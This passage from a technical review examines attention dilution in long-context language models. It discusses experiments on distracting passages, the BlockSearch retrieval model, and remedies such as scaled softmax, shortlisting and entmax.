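Gao and colleagues sharpened the softmax in Llama-3.1-8B by dividing all the logits by a temperature of 0.9, which widens every margin by about 11%. This should increase the right passage's lead if it already has the highest logits, but accuracy fell at every proportion of hard passages. They suggest that the model had learned to work at a temperature of 1 and that the change disturbed the rest of its processing. Methods that scale the softmax with input length usually let the model adapt during training.

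The failure doesn't refute dilution, because the new temperature affected every head, including those that need to spread their attention. More selective changes have worked better, including those that Zhu and colleagues and Ye and colleagues made using retrieval heads.

After a model has read an input, Bansal and colleagues train only its query matrices for a few steps on short random stretches of that input, leaving the keys and values unchanged. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 30.8% to 43.6% on long dialogues and from 40.0% to 46.0% on questions about several documents. In artificial tests where they knew which tokens held the evidence, those tokens also kept more attention as the input grew.

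Using the same amount of computation to have the model write more reasoning before it answered helped less. The researchers proved that, within one attention layer, a newly written token can carry no more of the needed token's signal than the attention it gives that token. Extra reasoning therefore helps little if no step finds the evidence.

The proof that training widens the margin assumes that the training rewards attention to the needed token. The actual training rewards only next-word prediction and doesn't specify which token will be needed. Training may also help by adapting the model to the vocabulary or format of the input. Attention and accuracy rose together, which suggests that a wider margin helped, but the method changed the queries in every layer, so the results can't isolate the margin as the cause.

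### Shorter inputs or fewer competitors

Gao and colleagues also tested whether removing passages improves accuracy, and their result seems to contradict Liu's. One series of inputs started with 80% hard and 20% random passages, and they removed only hard ones. Another started with the opposite mix, and they removed only random ones. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series as the inputs shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard passages worked better only when almost none remained. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by shortening the input.

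This fits poorly with their own explanation, because if hard passages take nearly all the competing attention, removing 84,000 tokens of them should help more than removing the same amount of random text. One possible reason is that random Wikipedia passages compete too. When Gao and colleagues used no hard passages, lengthening the input from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 2 points with the repeated text and 6 points with random passages. On HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one fact, the score fell by 16.5 and 31 points respectively. Liu's filler of numbers, word lists and repeated sentences is more like the repeated text.

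A third series shortened the input while keeping the share of hard passages constant, and accuracy rose similarly whether that share was 20, 50 or 80%. Gao and colleagues treat this as the pure effect of length. But cutting the input to a fifth of its length also removes four fifths of the hard passages, and the dilution formula depends on their number, not their share.

Their full results allow a fairer comparison between an input of 32,000 tokens with 80% hard passages and one of 128,000 tokens with 20%. Both contain about 25,600 tokens of hard text, but the longer input has about 96,000 more tokens of the repeated text.

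| Model | Questions | Accuracy, 32,000 tokens | Accuracy, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Google questions | 71.5 | 70.5 |
| | HotpotQA | 58.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Google questions | 57.0 | 34.0 |
| | HotpotQA | 44.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Google questions | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| | HotpotQA | 73.5 | 68.5 |

On the Google questions, the extra neutral text made almost no difference to Llama or the large Qwen model, as Liu would predict, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 23 points. The effect of length therefore varies by model, and Liu tested no model beyond 32,000 tokens. Two of the three models lost more on HotpotQA than on the Google questions, so length may make combining facts harder than it makes finding one. With 200 questions per condition, differences of a few points may be noise.

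*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) kept the length and number of passages the same. Each input had one passage with the answer and 19 without it, all about 50 words long. In one condition, a search program had ranked all 19 as highly relevant. In the other, 15 of the 19 were real passages from far down the ranking. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

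| Model | Answer passage only | 19 hard passages | 4 hard and 15 low-ranked passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

Replacing most of the hard passages recovered only 15 to 21% of the loss, and Qwen's improvement in exact answers was small enough to be due to chance. A score that gave credit for partly correct answers improved clearly in both models. With 80-word passages, Qwen's exact-answer score did not improve.

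The four remaining hard passages, rather than length, may have caused the rest of the loss. If the first few hard passages cause most of the loss, removing the other 15 would produce only a small recovery. Testing an input of the same length with no hard passages would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why reasoning tasks remain unsettled

Liu claims only that length does little harm to retrieval, and accepts that it may still harm reasoning. Du and colleagues' essay experiments suggest that visible text can hurt reasoning even more than an unfamiliar gap does. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 70.6% to 35.5%, compared with the 15-point loss when they hid 30,000 tokens of filler. The essays were unrelated to the problems, but they were ordinary prose and may have competed for attention.

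Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested models on puzzles about where people go and what they carry, with the facts scattered through old books. Arjmandi kept every fact and cut irrelevant text, aiming for a quarter of the original length. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 19.6% to 27.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 32.5% to 42.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same at both lengths, at around 73% and 94% respectively.

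Irrelevant text thus hurt the two weaker models but not the two stronger ones. The averages probably understate the effect, because a quarter of the puzzles had no irrelevant text to remove. Removing the irrelevant text also brought the facts closer to one another and to the question, so the gains could come from shorter distances or from less competition.

In a second task, the models had to follow connections through a long list. Arjmandi removed connections that had the same format as the needed ones but could not affect the answer. None of the four models improved significantly. With only 50 problems, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but it doesn't support the idea that similar format alone makes text a strong competitor.

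In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added unrelated text or a misleading passage to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found that stronger models can also be affected.

| Model | No added text | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
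| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |

Random documents lowered all three scores by about 6 points, although they cannot offer a rival answer to a mathematics problem. Misleading text harmed DeepSeek-R1 far more than random text did, but harmed gpt-oss-120b less. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The results show that irrelevant text can harm reasoning, but Lee and colleagues can't separate the effect of its content from that of its length because they did not match the added texts for length or include a neutral filler such as repeated words.

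Liu's exam-question test comes closest to separating the effect of length from the effect of the filler's content. At 4,096 tokens, visible neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by only 1.6 points, but Liu did not repeat that condition at greater lengths. Running it at 30,000 tokens, with hidden filler and ordinary prose for comparison, would show how much of the loss that Du and colleagues found comes from length alone.

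## Retrieval from a million-token collection of documents

Lengthening an input usually adds competing text and moves facts farther from the question, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Hiding the extra text can itself hurt performance. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, by Siddharth Gollapudi and colleagues, avoids the problem by using BlockSearch, a model whose input can grow without changing any distances. BlockSearch reads a collection of up to 10,000 documents, followed by a query, and writes the four-digit code of the document that answers it.

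### Documents without an order

BlockSearch is a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, retrained for this one task. Each document is at most 300 tokens long and includes its own code. Its tokens attend only to earlier tokens in the same document, and RoPE's position numbers restart at zero with every document. The query always begins at position 300 and can attend to the whole collection.

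A word at position 50 of its document is therefore 250 positions from the start of the query, whether the document comes first or last. Early documents gain no advantage from the causal mask, because no document can attend to another. If two documents swap places and keep their codes, the softmax adds up the same terms in a different order, so the answer stays the same apart from rounding. A document therefore can't be missed because it is in the middle of the collection. A larger collection also doesn't produce rotations that were absent from training, because the longest distance stays the same.

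Position within a document can still matter, because a fact in the first sentence is farther from the query than one in the last. But that distance is the same in a collection of 500 documents as in one of 10,000, so it can't explain why retrieval from the larger collection is harder. The tests did retain a trace of order, because each document's code depended on its place in the sorted collection. Fixing each document's code instead led to the same loss of attention.

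The main test used 400 queries from MS MARCO. For each query, the team took the document with the answer and 24 similar documents without it, for a total of 10,000 documents and about 950,000 tokens. To make smaller collections, the team kept all 400 answer documents and a random selection of the rest. BlockSearch had been trained on only 256 documents at a time.

| Documents | BlockSearch, % correct | Conventional retriever, % correct | Right document's share of layer 19 output |
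|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 0.68 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 38.5 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 0.01 |

The conventional retriever has the same base model and training data, but it represents the query and each document as a single vector and picks the closest match. It scores every document separately, so documents don't compete for attention, yet its accuracy also fell by 75 points. The larger collections are themselves harder because they contain more of the look-alikes chosen for each query. The 500-document collection has only 100 documents besides the answers, so it contains on average about 0.25 of a query's 24 look-alikes, while the full collection contains all 24.

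Dilution therefore has to explain only the gap between the two systems. At 10,000 documents, that gap is 20 points on MS MARCO and 79 points on HotpotQA, where the retriever still scored 79.5% and BlockSearch 0.5%. Google's Gemini-3-flash, tested on MS MARCO without special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. This is close to the retriever's fall, so the drop may mostly reflect the harder task.

### What layer 19 passes on

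Gollapudi and colleagues took the combined output of all the attention heads in a layer, at the last token before the model writes the code, and split it into a part that comes from the right document and a part that comes from everything else. The share in the table is the length of the right document's part divided by the length of the whole output. Unlike an attention weight, this share takes the value vectors into account. They focused on layer 19 of 28, counting from zero, because the model begins to settle on the code's first digit there.

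As the right document's share of the output's length fell from 0.91 to 0.01, the share from other documents rose from 0.28 to 0.87. (The parts point in different directions, so the shares need not add up to 1.) The share from the word that opens every document, which many heads use as an attention sink, rose only from 0.21 to 0.35. The whole output shrank by only 36%, so the layer was still passing on content, but mostly from the wrong documents.

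The growing number of documents explains less than half of this collapse. In the six heads of layer 19 that do the retrieving, the right document's typical attention weight fell from 0.82 to 0.002. If the logits had stayed the same, the twentyfold growth of the collection would have reduced the weight only to about 0.19. The right document's log-odds fell by 7.94, of which the larger collection accounts for $\ln 20 = 3.00$. The rest arose because the right document's logits fell relative to the others'. Its highest logit dropped from 25.3 to 13.9.

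The design of BlockSearch helps to locate this second loss because a document's keys don't depend on the rest of the collection. If the document's logits fall, the query's vectors must have changed. By layer 19, those vectors have gathered information from thousands of documents, and dilution in the earlier layers may have degraded them. Nobody has yet tested this, for example by inserting the query's vectors from a run on a small collection into a run on a large one.

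### Finding a document and naming it

For each attention head, Gollapudi and colleagues ranked documents by the highest logit among their tokens. At every collection size, at least one head ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, although this signal also weakened as the collection grew. When the researchers added these logits across the heads in layer 19, the right document came first for 97% of queries in the smallest collection and 1% in the largest.

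The clearest figures come from a second model, SmolLM2-360M, retrained in the same way. With 10,000 documents, the model never named the right document, but in its best layer at least one attention head ranked the right document first for 15% of queries. That figure is generous, because it counts a query if any head is right, and the model has no way to identify that head.

In one of the paper's tables, the figure for the Qwen model is near 100% at every size, which conflicts with the conclusion that the signal weakens. Ties may explain this, because all documents open with the same word at the same position, and a head that uses this word as a sink can give every document the same top score.

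In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap, which they call "know but don't tell", in three ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models lists of 100 key-value pairs or 30 documents and put the needed item in one of 11 places. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify the place from the last token's vector. On key-value pairs, the best layer's classifier was almost perfect, even when the model answered wrongly. On documents, it beat the model's own accuracy at every place.

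The comparison favours the classifier because it only has to choose among 11 places, while the model has to write the answer. A model can also encode where a fact is without copying enough of its content to use it. In BlockSearch, the content had largely disappeared from the layer's output.

Lu and colleagues also found that facts in the middle took more layers to locate. In lists of up to 50 documents, the model answered less accurately for positions where the classifier did best at a later layer. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a position effect could arise even after a model has found the fact, because too few layers may remain to turn the fact into an answer.

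### Why softmax spreads out

The loss of attention in BlockSearch has a mathematical basis. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that every softmax head must eventually spread its attention thinly. Suppose a head's logits for $n$ tokens all lie between $m$ and $M$, and let $\delta = M - m$ be their spread. The numerator of any attention weight is at most $e^M$, and the denominator has $n$ terms of at least $e^m$ each, so

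$$a_j \le \frac{e^M}{n\,e^m} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

If the spread of the logits has an upper limit, every attention weight must approach zero as $n$ grows. In a transformer with a finite vocabulary, the logits are bounded, and so is their spread, because the input vectors come from a finite set, the layers are continuous functions, and attention only averages vectors.

The proof doesn't show that this happens at the lengths people use. In Google's Gemma 2B, given about 4,000 tokens of code, the average spread was 5.69, which limits any single token to 7% of a head's attention. But the largest spread was 14.78, and at that value the bound doesn't limit a token's share until the input exceeds 2.6 million tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a few sharp heads could stay focused even in very long inputs.

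Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Lowering the softmax temperature when attention became too spread out raised the last two figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%. The gain may be small partly because the task itself gets harder. With more items drawn from the same range, the largest and second largest are closer together, and the head more often gives the highest logit to the wrong one.

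Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, makes the logits grow with the length of the input:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{(s \ln n)\, z_j}}{\sum_{m} e^{(s \ln n)\, z_m}},$$

where $z_j$ is the original logit and $s$ is a number that the model learns. The logarithm came from an experiment. Nakanishi let a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for each length up to 1,024 tokens, and the learned values followed a logarithmic curve. This fits the dilution formula, in which the margin a needed token requires grows with $\ln n$.

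If the needed token's logit is higher than all the others by $D$, and the others are equal, its weight becomes

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-sD}}.$$

As $n$ grows, the weight approaches 1 if $D$ is greater than $1/s$ and 0 if $D$ is smaller, so the required margin no longer depends on length. With $s = 0.43$, that margin is about 2.3. The table compares this with ordinary softmax. At 1,000 tokens, scaling triples the logits, so a margin of 3 corresponds to a margin of about 9 under ordinary softmax.

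| Tokens | Ordinary softmax, margin 9 | Scaled, margin 3 | Scaled, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

Scaling doesn't help the model distinguish a needle from a perfect look-alike, because it raises both logits equally. In Nakanishi's tests, small models trained with the scaled softmax on texts of 1,024 tokens found needles fairly reliably in inputs about ten times as long.

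### Three changes to BlockSearch

Gollapudi and colleagues used this remedy and two others to test their explanation:

- **Scaled logits.** They retrained BlockSearch with its logits multiplied by $s \ln N$, where $N$ is the number of documents.
- **Added sink.** They retrained it with an extra learned term in the softmax denominator.
- **Shortlist.** They left the trained model's weights unchanged. After layer 16 had scored the documents, only the 256 with the highest scores could enter the softmax in later layers.

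The table gives the percentage of queries for which each version named the right document.

| Version | MS MARCO, 500 | MS MARCO, 5,000 | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 10,000 | Google questions, 8,607 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Added sink | 96.5 | 21.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Scaled logits | 95.5 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| Shortlist | 96.0 | 38.2 | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
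| Scaled logits and shortlist | 95.5 | 38.2 | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Conventional retriever | 95.5 | 38.5 | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

With both scaled logits and a shortlist, BlockSearch matched the conventional retriever on the largest MS MARCO collection. The paper's summary gives 20.0% for this version instead of 20.5%, a difference of two queries out of 400. On HotpotQA, the shortlist alone did better than the two changes combined.

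The changes barely affected scores on the smallest collection, where there was little room for improvement. A remedy for dilution should produce this pattern, whereas a general improvement to the model would probably also have raised scores on small collections with harder questions.

The sink's failure also fits the explanation, because a sink doesn't change the proportions of attention among the documents and so can't restore the right document's share. But the sink is a weak control because the team switched it off for the final tests, which meant it could affect only what the model learned in training. Switching it on raised the score on the largest collection from 2.5% to only 2.8%.

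The shortlist experiment is the strongest evidence because, unlike correlations such as Liu's, it changed which documents could compete for attention, and most of the lost accuracy returned. The method had no information about which document was right. Its shortlist still included the right one for 96% of queries, even though the same kind of score almost never ranked it first.

The shortlist also kept the highest-scoring rivals and removed the rest. A single strong distractor would usually have stayed on the list and continued to cause errors, so much of the damage must have come from the combined weight of thousands of weaker rivals, as dilution predicts.

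However, a shortlist does more than reduce dilution. It also leaves fewer wrong documents to copy a code from, and it gives the later layers 256 documents, the same number BlockSearch had in training. The scaled logits help separate dilution from these other effects because they removed no documents and still recovered most of the loss on MS MARCO. But the model with scaled logits was trained separately, and the comparison uses only one model of each kind.

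Scaling also only partly corrected the attention. In the largest collection, the right document's median weight in the retrieving heads was 0.02, eleven times as high as in the original model but still small. The model with scaling answered only about one query in six correctly, so this median mainly describes the failures.

The improvement carried over to a task unlike those in training. The LIMIT test uses a collection of short biographies that list what people like, with typical queries such as "Who likes Joshua Trees?" With 5,000 biographies, the original BlockSearch found none of the right answers. With both changes it found about 15% of them, compared with about 4% for the conventional retriever.

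The team tried the remedies only on the Qwen model, although SmolLM2 had the same collapse, with the right document's share of the output falling from 0.64 to almost zero. The largest collections were also about 40 times the size of those in training. A model working within its trained length may have learned logits large enough to keep its attention focused, so the experiment doesn't show how often dilution causes errors in ordinary use. And because BlockSearch treats all positions in the collection alike, its improvement with the remedies doesn't explain why other models favour the start or the end.

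### Attention that can reach zero

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace softmax with entmax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero:

$$a_j = \big[(\alpha - 1)\, z_j - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha - 1)}.$$

The subscript + means that negative values are set to zero, and $\tau$ is a threshold chosen so that the weights sum to 1. $\alpha$ controls how readily weights become zero. If $\alpha = 2$ and the two highest logits are 3 and 2.5, the threshold is 2.25 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Adding any number of tokens with logits below 2.25 doesn't change either weight.

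With a fixed setting, a head can ignore too much or too little as the input grows, so the team also built an adaptive version in which each head learns to scale its logits based on length and content. They trained models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested them on longer needle tasks. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Attention | Simple needle, 2K | Simple needle, 8K | Simple needle, 16K | Harder needle, 4K | Harder needle, 8K |
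|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Scaled softmax | 99.8 | 92.0 | 75.2 | 64.4 | 14.8 |
| Entmax | 99.8 | 21.6 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 7.2 |
| Adaptive entmax | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 25.4 |

On the simple task at 16,000 tokens, plain entmax did barely better than softmax. Scaling the logits helped much more, and scaling combined with entmax worked best. Mathematically, entmax can keep attention concentrated by giving irrelevant tokens zero weight, but the trained model still has to score those tokens below the threshold. On the harder task, even the adaptive version found only a quarter of the needles at four times its training length, so concentrated attention did not solve the whole problem.

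Entmax can also select whole blocks of text. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way, then applies ordinary softmax within the selected blocks. This resembles BlockSearch's shortlist, except that the number of blocks varies with the query and the model learns the selection in training. The method skipped 75% of the attention computation and was about as accurate as full attention. If dilution had been making the full-attention model miss many answers, removing that much competing text might have raised accuracy. However, selecting blocks can also discard useful text, which could hide such a gain.
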